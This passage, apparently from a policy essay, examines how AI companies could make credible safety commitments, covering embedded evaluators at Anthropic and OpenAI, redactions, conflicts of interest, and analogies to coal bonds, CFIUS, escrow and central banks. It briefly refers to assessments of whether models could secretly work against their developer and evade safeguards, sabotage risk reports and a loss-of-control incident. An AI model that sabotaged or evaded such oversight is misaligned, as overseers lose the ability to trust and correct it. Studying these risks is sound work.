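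Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 that embedded evaluators could publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who say both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

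Anthropic announced its terms with the nonprofit METR on October 15. Six METR employees have office space and company computers at Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can make METR remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing what it removed.

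Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Employee-like; METR has this | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in tier 1 and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

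OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out what each will do. METR will examine reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the staff they talk to |
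| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

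thezvi considers all four good choices and the work worthwhile, but says that the terms are nothing like the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main job that Amodei had proposed for embedded evaluators.

### Access without the power to compel

An embedded evaluator who meets a refusal can only complain or leave, whereas a bank examiner can invoke the law. After the Hugging Face attack, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. It could have refused to let them come back.

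The November agreements leave much of this power with OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI won't confirm something.

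An employee may therefore have to report something alarming with the company's knowledge. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. thezvi argues that the firings may discourage other employees from talking to assessors, whether or not they were justified. All three researchers think OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise.

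OpenAI answers that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. This would be a reasonable start to a pilot if Altman hadn't already promised more.

Governments can demand information that evaluators can only request. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents, but usually long after the event. A resident examiner can ask for them the same day.

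### Who pays and who chooses

METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, but it does accept free use of their models. According to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, it raised $71 million from donors in six months.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that these tokens are worth millions of dollars and that METR has other ties to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. It received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges thinks that an accountant with such connections would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that comparing METR to a bank regulator is deeply misleading. Anthropic concedes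 that the comparison with bank examiners is imperfect.

These ties don't show that METR has softened a finding, and in November, just before Anthropic's shares went on sale, it published conclusions that were awkward for the company. But the state bank examiners were lenient without any evidence of personal gain, so the absence of a bribe isn't very reassuring.

The consulting firm Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Its AI business, Faculty, is also evaluating Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire might not meet that standard either. According to a report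 thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down.

Banks also pay for much of their supervision, through fees that the authorities set. A bank that dislikes its grade can't stop paying, but banks have sometimes been able to change regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide converted its bank to a savings bank, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency with a reputation for leniency. Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and Congress later abolished the agency.

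AI companies can choose their evaluators directly, and can choose different ones next time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. METR and Redwood have described how this affected their Hugging Face report. They changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They say that, apart from redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions, but that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their decisions. AI evaluators may find it as hard to risk losing future access as auditors in Gujarat found it to risk losing future fees.

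A central fund that paid evaluators and assigned them at random would reduce this pressure, but it would have far fewer organisations to choose from than Gujarat's regulator. Gyges notes that METR has only about 35 employees, and few other groups can do the same work. Even a random draw among three or four qualified groups would stop a company from dropping one because of a critical report. The companies would need to give the fund authority over evaluators' access, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered to do.

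### Six people in a company of thousands

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, including about 15 interviews. That is 27.5 person-weeks on essentially one question. At that rate, six people working 50 weeks a year could complete about 11 such studies if they did nothing else.

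Six evaluators is not obviously a small number for a company of Anthropic's size. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, or one examiner for every 2,400. If Anthropic has 5,000 employees, METR has one evaluator for every 830. But bank examiners work with established accounting rules and grades. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of measuring whether AI might escape human control is still at an early stage, and that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. If she is right, the evaluators will have to invent many of their methods as they go, and six people will not get through much of that work.

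AI agents can do some of the reading, though not yet reliably. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Hirtle and colleagues' results suggest that adding people would be worthwhile, and the cost would be trivial for companies of this size.

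### Secrets and redactions

Bank examiners can keep the grades they give banks secret because they have the power to act on them. An embedded evaluator's main power is to tell the public what they find, so redactions reduce that power.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could still state its main conclusions, including that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued, in remarks quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which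 would add to the danger.

That is a serious argument for hiding research methods, but a weaker one for being vague about the speed of research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Anthropic could have written "roughly two" without helping any competitor. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The public learned of the difference because METR had read both versions, which is the best evidence so far that access inside a company is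 worth having.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that study, which began before the embedded programme. The October terms allow only narrow redactions, so they should leave more of the evidence visible.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy safety practices that work, outside scientists could help set standards, and readers could judge how well an evaluator had done the job. In Gujarat, engineers checked the auditors by repeating their measurements, and publishing the evidence lets anyone make a similar check. When the evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator with the same access could recheck it.

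Companies also have reason to worry about leaks, since an evaluator who works at two rival developers could carry secrets between them. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded in one company from working at another at the same time. METR colleagues on other projects with Anthropic can't see the work of Anthropic's METR team. Hackers also target evaluators, and an organisation holding the secrets of several frontier developers would be a very attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and in May they probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

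### What follows a bad finding

Outside reviews have led Anthropic to correct its reports, though changing a document is a small burden for a company. In 2025 the company asked METR to review drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage its work. An early version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic fixed many of the problems, the final version listed 3 and 9. After a similar review in May 2026, METR (2026) expected the company to update a report it had already published.

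A finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold could harm its developer far more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on METR's later evidence. METR can't order Anthropic to act on either finding. Anthropic did delay pretraining its next model, but it had disclosed that delay in October, before METR published.

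Evaluators can still deter cheating if rivals hear about it. In the earlier example, a company gains $10 billion from a year of secret training. With no enforcer, it risks only the value of its rivals' continued cooperation, *V*. If evaluators catch half of all breaches and tell the rivals, *V* has to be at least $20 billion to deter cheating. If they catch 80%, $12.5 billion is enough. But if the company can redact half of those findings before its rivals see them, the rivals learn of only 40% of breaches. *V* then has to be at least $25 billion, which is more than when evaluators catch half of all breaches and nothing is redacted.

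The White House accord does not specify how auditors should conduct the audits it calls for, and Trump has called it only "morally binding". An evaluator's finding would lead to a definite penalty if a law, a court order or a contract required one.

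## Bonds, escrow and monitored agreements with penalties

A penalty is most certain when the company hands over the stake in advance. If the company breaks its promise, the third party only has to keep the stake, rather than collect money from a company that is fighting it in court. American coal companies, for example, must post a bond before they can start mining. Foreign investors and companies facing prosecution accept a looser arrangement, agreeing to conditions that a government agency can later enforce.

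### Hostages in trade

Medieval rulers sometimes sealed a treaty by sending a son or daughter to live at the other ruler's court as a hostage. In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) argued that businesses use something similar to support trade. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985) explains how a hostage can benefit the party that gives it up.

Suppose a supplier has to spend $10 on special equipment before the buyer knows whether it will want the product. Making the product then costs another $30. It will turn out to be worth anything from nothing to $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. If the buyer can cancel for free, it will confirm only half its orders, and the supplier has to charge $50 to break even. If the buyer posts a $10 deposit that the supplier keeps after a cancellation, the supplier can break even at $40. The buyer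 now confirms 70% of its orders and is $2 better off on average, even after the deposits it loses. (The numbers are illustrative, but the equations are Williamson's.)

But the supplier may try to keep the deposit unfairly. It could provoke a cancellation by holding back information or doing only the minimum the contract requires. It could claim to have bought the special equipment, buy something cheaper, and then use a technicality to keep the money. Williamson thinks the danger is especially great if the supplier could use its equipment to enter the buyer's own market. Rival AI companies already compete in the same markets, so they would be poor holders of each other's deposits.

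One way to keep the holder from seizing a hostage unfairly is to choose one the holder doesn't want. Williamson advises a king who loves his two daughters equally, and only has to prove his good faith, to send the ugly one. A hostage the holder doesn't want suits a supplier less well, because a supplier wants compensation when the buyer cancels. But an agreement to slow down AI only has to deter cheating, so the holder doesn't need to profit. The bakers' deposits are therefore safer with the notary, who would give a forfeited deposit to the village school, than with the other baker.

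Assets other than cash can also serve as the hostage. Williamson describes franchise chains that make shop owners rent their sites from the chain on short leases. An owner who cuts corners can lose the lease and any investment in the shop that he can't take with him.

### Coal mines and the cost of repair

Since 1977, federal law has required American coal companies to restore the land they mine. Before digging, a company must give the regulator, usually a state agency, a bond that pays for the restoration if the company doesn't do it. eCFR's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*, part of the government's online code of regulations, sets out how the bond works:

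1. The regulator estimates what it would cost to do the work itself and sets the bond at that amount. It adjusts the bond if the mine grows or costs change.
2. The company gets 60% back once it has refilled and regraded the land and controlled the drainage.
3. It gets more back when plants are growing, but the regulator keeps enough to pay someone else to replant.
4. It gets the rest back when it has finished all the work and the plants have survived for a set period, usually five years, or ten in dry areas.

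Before each bond release, the company must advertise its application in a local newspaper, and neighbours can demand a hearing. The rules also protect the company against wrongful seizure. The regulator must give its reasons in writing and explain how the company can still avoid losing the bond. It must return any money left over after the restoration, so it gains nothing by seizing too much.

In 2017 regulators held $10.2 billion in these bonds, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress. Surety companies, insurers that pay if the mining company doesn't, guaranteed 76% of the total. Another 12% was collateral such as cash. The remaining 12% was in self-bonds, in which a company that looks financially sound simply promises to pay.

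A self-bond loses value as the company's finances worsen, just when the regulator is more likely to need it. Three of the largest American coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion in self-bonds between them. A company that no longer qualifies for self-bonding has 90 days to find another bond or stop mining. Wyoming ordered one company to replace a $411 million self-bond in 2015, but the company went bankrupt before doing so. The state let it keep mining without a valid bond, because a working mine seemed more likely to earn the money for its own restoration. The company eventually replaced the bond, about 17 months after the order. If it had gone into liquidation first, Wyoming would have had a priority claim to only $61 million. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds, and notes that Congress had not done so by February 2026.

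Bonds from outsiders failed when regulators set them too low. Mining companies forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the restoration in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, and regulators had not yet worked out the cost of the rest. Part of the problem is that regulators are not allowed to approve a mine that they expect to pollute water for years, so the bond includes nothing for long-term water treatment. Such pollution may still appear late in the mine's life, when the company can no longer pay. An AI deposit could likewise leave out the worst outcomes if regulators approved only projects they expected to be safe.

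A stake does little to deter anyone if the holder can't afford to seize it, a problem West Virginia faced with its mine restoration bonds. *Testimony of Erin Savage* (2022), given to Congress on behalf of the environmental group Appalachian Voices, put the cost of restoring mines in seven eastern states at $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion. The states held less than $4 billion in bonds, and one surety company had guaranteed 66% of West Virginia's. When a mining company called ERP Environmental defaulted in 2020, the state feared that ERP's bankruptcy would ruin the surety. DeSmog's *Exposed* (2020) quotes court filings in which the state also warned that its reserve fund, which held $61.6 million for mine restoration, could be overwhelmed. So West Virginia had ERP placed in receivership, under outside management, instead of letting it go bankrupt.

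Companies can also avoid clearly defaulting. Virginia Conservation Network (2026), another environmental group, describes "zombie mines" that for years produce no coal and undergo little restoration. A deadline would help, since an inspector can more easily establish that a date has passed than that a company has given up.

The coal bond can be based on the cost of refilling a pit, which engineers can estimate. An AI company that breaks a pause leaves nothing comparable to repair, so its deposit would have to reflect the gain from cheating, which is much harder to estimate.

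### Promises in return for permission

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. The president can block a deal, so companies often negotiate a mitigation agreement to get approval. They may promise to store data in the United States, keep foreign owners away from certain systems, or appoint a government-approved security director. Many must also pay for an outside monitor or auditor who reports to the government.

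By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security Newswire), a former CFIUS official writes that any government lawyer would strike out words such as "believe" and "should", which the White House accord uses, because nobody could show that a company had broken a term worded that way. The word "shall", by contrast, creates a duty that a monitor can check.

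T-Mobile accepted such an agreement in 2018 to win approval for its merger with Sprint, because its main owner is the German company Deutsche Telekom. Between August 2020 and June 2021 it failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data, and it was slow to report some of the incidents. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger and said the data had stayed within law enforcement agencies. CFIUS concluded that the breaches had harmed national security. In August 2024, three years after the last breach, it announced that it had fined the company $60 million, the largest penalty in the committee's history. The fine was equal to less than seven hours of T-Mobile's 2023 revenue, which was about $79 billion.

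The committee could have imposed a much larger fine. For agreements made since late December 2024, the maximum for each breach is $5 million, the value of the deal or the value of the company's stake in the business, whichever is greatest. But the committee has seldom fined anyone, and had announced only two penalties before 2023. It fined another company $8.5 million after the majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, which left the security director position vacant and the board's security committee unable to function. Owners can sometimes remove an internal monitor they dislike, unless an outsider has to approve the removal.

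CFIUS has the most power over a company before it approves a deal, while the company still wants that approval. A government could likewise ask AI companies to promise to slow down when they need its permission, for instance to build a large data centre. Once the data centre is running, the government would have to rely on penalties.

### Monitors in place of prosecution

American prosecutors make similar bargains with companies that have already broken the law. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file criminal charges but suspend them, often for three years, while the company pays a fine and reforms. If the company breaks the agreement, prosecutors can resume the case, and the company has usually already admitted the facts. Some agreements require an independent monitor. The company pays the monitor and typically proposes the candidates, but prosecutors must approve the choice,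 and they receive the monitor's reports.

Lindsey Gallo, Kendall Lynch and Rimmy Tomy found in *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (2023) that companies with one of these monitors committed roughly a fifth fewer violations while the monitor was there, but the improvement did not last after the monitor left. Prosecutors don't assign monitors at random, so the companies that got one may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that monitors restrain a company while they are present but do less to change it permanently. That is a reason to keep evaluators inside AI companies for as long as the promise lasts.

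Boeing's January 2021 agreement had no independent monitor. Prosecutors had charged the company with deceiving regulators about the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed and killed 346 people. Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and reported on its own progress. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing disputed this but agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor.

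A judge rejected that deal, partly because of its process for choosing the monitor. In 2025 the department, under a new administration, agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion and hired a compliance consultant. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 but objected that the new deal did not hold Boeing properly to account. A conviction could have endangered the federal contracts of one of the country's main makers of military aircraft. The trigger worked and Boeing paid more money, but it never suffered the penalty that was supposed to make it keep its promise.

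### Why courts reject large penalties

Two AI companies might prefer to avoid government agencies and write their own contract that makes whichever one breaks a joint pause pay the other $25 billion. An American or English court might refuse to enforce the payment, because contract damages in common-law countries are meant to compensate. Courts there will enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not a penalty designed to frighten a company into keeping its promise.

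American courts generally ask whether the agreed sum is reasonable in view of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. The UK Supreme Court adopted a looser test in 2015, in *Cavendish v Makdessi*. A clause now fails in England only if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in seeing the promise kept.

Part of the reasoning is that someone who can fully compensate the other side and still come out ahead should be free to break a contract. Williamson also cites the economists Clarkson, Miller and Muris, who argue that a party that stands to collect a large penalty has a reason to provoke a breach. Critics of the rule include Judge Richard Posner, who had to apply it in *Lake River v. Carborundum* (1985) but argued that agreeing to a penalty can be a sensible way for a company to make its promise credible, which is what an AI company would be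 trying to do.

Suppose company A gains $10 billion by breaking the pause, and company B loses $2 billion in sales. If the court replaces the $25 billion penalty with B's actual loss, A still comes out $8 billion ahead, even if it is certain to be caught. The main harm a pause is meant to prevent would fall on the public, which isn't a party to the contract. B could argue that its own loss is too uncertain to measure or, in an English court, that it has a legitimate interest in avoiding a catastrophe. Either argument might succeed, but a rival deciding whether to stop its own training run would want more assurance that the penalty would be enforced.

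Calling the money a deposit may not solve the problem. In 1993 the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Jamaica, ordered a bank to return a 25% deposit on a land sale because the customary deposit was 10%. German law is more favourable because a judge generally can't reduce a penalty that a business agreed to in the course of trade. However, the companies might then need an American court to enforce the result. The simplest solution is a statute that authorises the forfeit, because the rule against penalty clauses applies to private contracts, not fines set by law.

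### Putting an AI company's stake in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds money or property and releases it when stated conditions are met. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put assets in escrow to back a promise not to dominate other countries, but they find several practical difficulties.

One question is when to return the assets. If the country recovers them on a fixed date, or when AI reaches a stated level, it can wait until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest setting the date well after the threshold, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. Coal regulators have less reason to worry about this, because a company can't easily undo a restored hillside after it gets its bond back. An AI company can start a training run at any time, so it should not recover its whole deposit while a breach would still be dangerous.

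Another suggestion is to house AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. Americans could keep using the chips remotely and so leave them there indefinitely, but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. A powerful country might try to take its chips back by force. If the host was ready to destroy them at once, that country would have to attack the host and the victim of its breach at the same time.

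This idea may suit companies better than countries. The company would keep earning money from the chips. The host could switch them off for a month before deciding whether to seize them, which would make a mistake less harmful. Losing chips would also slow the forbidden work directly. But chips become obsolete within a few years, so the company would have to keep replacing them. The host could also try to steal the models running on the chips.

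There are several possible holders for an AI company's stake:

| Holder | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A US government agency | Can seize the stake without a lawsuit, if a statute allows it | May spare a company that the government needs; China would not trust it |
| A commercial bank | Follows written instructions and has no stake in the race | Someone else has to decide whether there was a breach |
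| A surety company | Would lose money after a breach, so has a reason to watch | May be unable to pay a very large claim |
| A country hosting chips | Outside the control of the company's own government | May give in to pressure or take the chips for itself |

For an agreement among American companies, it seems best for a bank to hold the money and release it based on a separate monitor's findings. This way, the bank wouldn't have to judge questions about AI or trust the monitor with the money.

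### How large the deposit would have to be

The earlier example of secret training, with a gain of $10 billion a year and a 50% chance of detection, gives a rough idea of the deposit's size. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares the deposit with revenue at that rate, assuming the company places no value on its rivals' cooperation.

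| Inspection | Chance that the holder acts on a finding | Deposit needed | Anthropic's revenue over |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 80% | $6.25 billion | 5 weeks |
| After 1 year | 80% | $25 billion | 4 months |
| After 1 year | 40% | $50 billion | 9 months |
| After 2 years, with the second year of cheating worth three times the first | 80% | $100 billion | 18 months |

A company that has just raised $81 billion from investors could afford the smaller deposits. A company that keeps its promise loses only the use of the money. If the deposit earned 4% a year and the company could have made 12% elsewhere, a $25 billion deposit would cost it $2 billion a year. The company probably couldn't afford the largest deposit, and even that would be too small to deter cheating if cheating could win the whole race.

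A fixed deposit also shrinks quickly relative to a fast-growing company's revenue. A $1.4 billion deposit would have equalled Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter of 2025, but only about a week's revenue a year later. Coal regulators often review their bonds only every two and a half years. Patell and Guest suggest that the amount in escrow could rise as the economy grows. A company's deposit could similarly be a fixed share of its revenue, topped up every quarter. The agreement would need to treat a missed payment as a breach. Otherwise, a company could let its deposit shrink relative to its revenue before cheating.

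### False alarms and forgiven breaches

A large deposit makes false accusations expensive. If the monitor wrongly accuses an honest company in 2% of years, inspections are annual, and there is an 80% chance that the holder acts, the deposit has to rise to about $26 billion and an honest company loses about $420 million a year on average. A second team could review each finding. If it confirms 90% of the correct findings and rejects 90% of the false ones, the deposit has to rise to about $28 billion, because a few real cheats escape, but the honest company's average loss falls to about $45 million a year. Such a review looks well worth having if it takes weeks rather than months.

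The agreement should also prevent anyone from profiting from a false alarm. As with the bakers' deposits, the forfeited money could go to an outsider, such as a charity that neither the rivals nor the monitor controls. Smaller forfeits for smaller breaches would reduce the harm from mistakes.

The opposite mistake is to forgive a real breach. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, admitted in 2017 to breaking American sanctions on Iran. The US government suspended part of the punishment, including a ban on buying American technology, as long as ZTE kept to a settlement. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and imposed the ban. ZTE depended on American chips, so it stopped its main operations within weeks.

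President Trump then discussed the matter with Xi and told the department to help get ZTE back into business. ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted a compliance team that the department chose. Cutting off ZTE's chips was a far more powerful penalty than any fine, but so severe that the government lifted it within three months.

The US government has more reason to protect a leading American AI company, whose models it may use for defence and whose lead over China it wants to keep. The company will know this. A $25 billion forfeit that the government waives four times out of five deters cheating no better than a $5 billion forfeit that it always collects.

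An escrow contract could make the penalty harder to waive by copying the snapback of sanctions on Iran. The bank would pay out 30 days after the monitor found a violation unless an independent panel overturned the finding, so nobody would need the government's permission to collect. A government determined to save the company could still pass a law to stop the payment, or quietly give the company a contract worth as much as it had lost.

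## Handing the decision to an independent body

An escrow panel decides only whether a company has broken its promise. A government or company can also give an independent body the decision it expects to be tempted to make badly, as many governments have done with interest rates. Economists have worked out when this helps, and they debate the results from decades of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up bodies meant to put their missions ahead of profit.

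### Why a government appoints a stricter banker

*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) applies the time-inconsistency problem from the flood plain example to inflation. A government may promise stable prices but later be tempted to let prices rise faster than people expect, because firms then produce and hire more.

Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 1%, and the government wants output 2% above its normal level. Its loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between output and that target. If people expect no inflation, keeping prices stable gives a loss of 0² + 2² = 4, while 1% inflation gives 1² + 1² = 2. So the government inflates. People come to expect this and demand higher wages, so the government needs still more inflation to surprise them. The process stops when inflation reaches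 2%, because raising it further would add more to the loss than the extra output would remove. By then output is back to normal and the loss is 2² + 2² = 8, twice what it would be if people had been able to rely on a promise of stable prices.

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposes a remedy in which the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and then leaves the banker alone. In this example, if the banker gives inflation *w* times as much weight as the government does, average inflation is 2/*w* per cent. But a stricter banker does less to help in a slump. The table adds an unforeseen boom or slump of 2 per cent each year, with equal odds.

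| Weight on inflation | Average inflation | Output in a slump, after the policy response | Average loss, by the government's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the government itself) | 2% | 1% below normal | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.3% below | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 1.6% below | 7.0 |
| Inflation is all that matters | 0% | 2% below | 8.0 |

A government does best, even by its own standards, when it hands monetary policy to someone who is stricter on inflation than it is but still cares about output. A company might similarly gain by giving control of its training runs to people who worry more about safety than its managers do, if rivals would then stop expecting it to race. People who cared only about safety would probably block too many runs, and the company would have a strong reason to get rid of them.

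### What independence achieved

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment were no worse in the countries with independent banks.

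Adam Posen argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) that the same politics may produce both independence and low inflation. Where banks and savers are powerful, they push for low inflation and also defend the central bank's independence. In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), Campillo and Miron found that independence explained little of the variation in inflation after accounting for other differences between countries, such as how much they traded.

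*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson, examines countries that changed their laws to make their central banks more independent. Reform reduced inflation most where politicians faced moderate checks on their power. It did little where checks were strong, because policy was not too bad to begin with, or where they were so weak that politicians could ignore the new law. Zimbabwe strengthened its central bank's legal independence in 1995 and had hyperinflation little more than a decade later. In some countries, government spending rose after the reform, possibly because politicians who could no longer please their supporters with loose monetary policy used spending instead. A company that gave up control of its training runs might likewise put more effort into getting new capabilities out of its existing models.

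Bennett McCallum raised a more basic objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995). A government that can't be relied on to keep inflation low can't be relied on to leave its central banker alone either, so delegation moves the problem without solving it. In Turkey, for example, the central bank raised interest rates to 19% in March 2021, and President Erdoğan dismissed its governor two days later. Inflation passed 85% the following year.

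I think McCallum's objection is right as far as it goes, but it may be

 less damaging than it sounds, because overriding a central bank usually takes time and happens in public. With the banker of weight 4 in the table, a government that took back control during a slump would cut its loss that year by about 3.6. Delegation survives the slump if overriding the banker costs the government more than that in votes or reputation. New Zealand's 1989 central banking law made use of this. It let the government set aside the bank's inflation goal for up to a year at a time, but only by a published order.

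### A rule with no way out

Argentina tried to eliminate discretion over monetary policy. Prices rose by more than 2,000% in 1990, and in April 1991 Congress fixed the currency to the dollar by law. The central bank could issue money only if it held enough reserves, mostly in dollars, to back it. This was close to a currency board, which only exchanges local money for foreign money at a fixed rate. By 1994 inflation was below 5%.

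In 1995 a crisis in Mexico frightened depositors across Latin America and Argentine unemployment passed 18%, but the government kept the peg, which made it more believable. Argentines took out loans in dollars, which made the peg harder to abandon, since a devaluation would ruin people who earned pesos and owed dollars.

From 1998, keeping the peg also became more damaging. The dollar strengthened, Brazil's devaluation undercut Argentine exports, and the government kept borrowing. Under the peg, it could neither devalue nor print money to fight the recession. In December 2001 it limited bank withdrawals to stop a run. Dozens of people died in the unrest that followed, and the president resigned. Argentina defaulted on its debt, and in January 2002 Congress repealed the peg. The peso lost nearly three quarters of its value within six months, and the economy shrank by 11% that year.

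The peg was credible enough to hold for almost 11 years. But the dollar debts that made it credible also made its collapse far worse, and the law had no escape clause that would have allowed a smaller, earlier adjustment. An AI pause with no escape clause could end the same way. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, they could all resume at once with much more compute than they had when they stopped.

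### OpenAI's board and its five-day revolt

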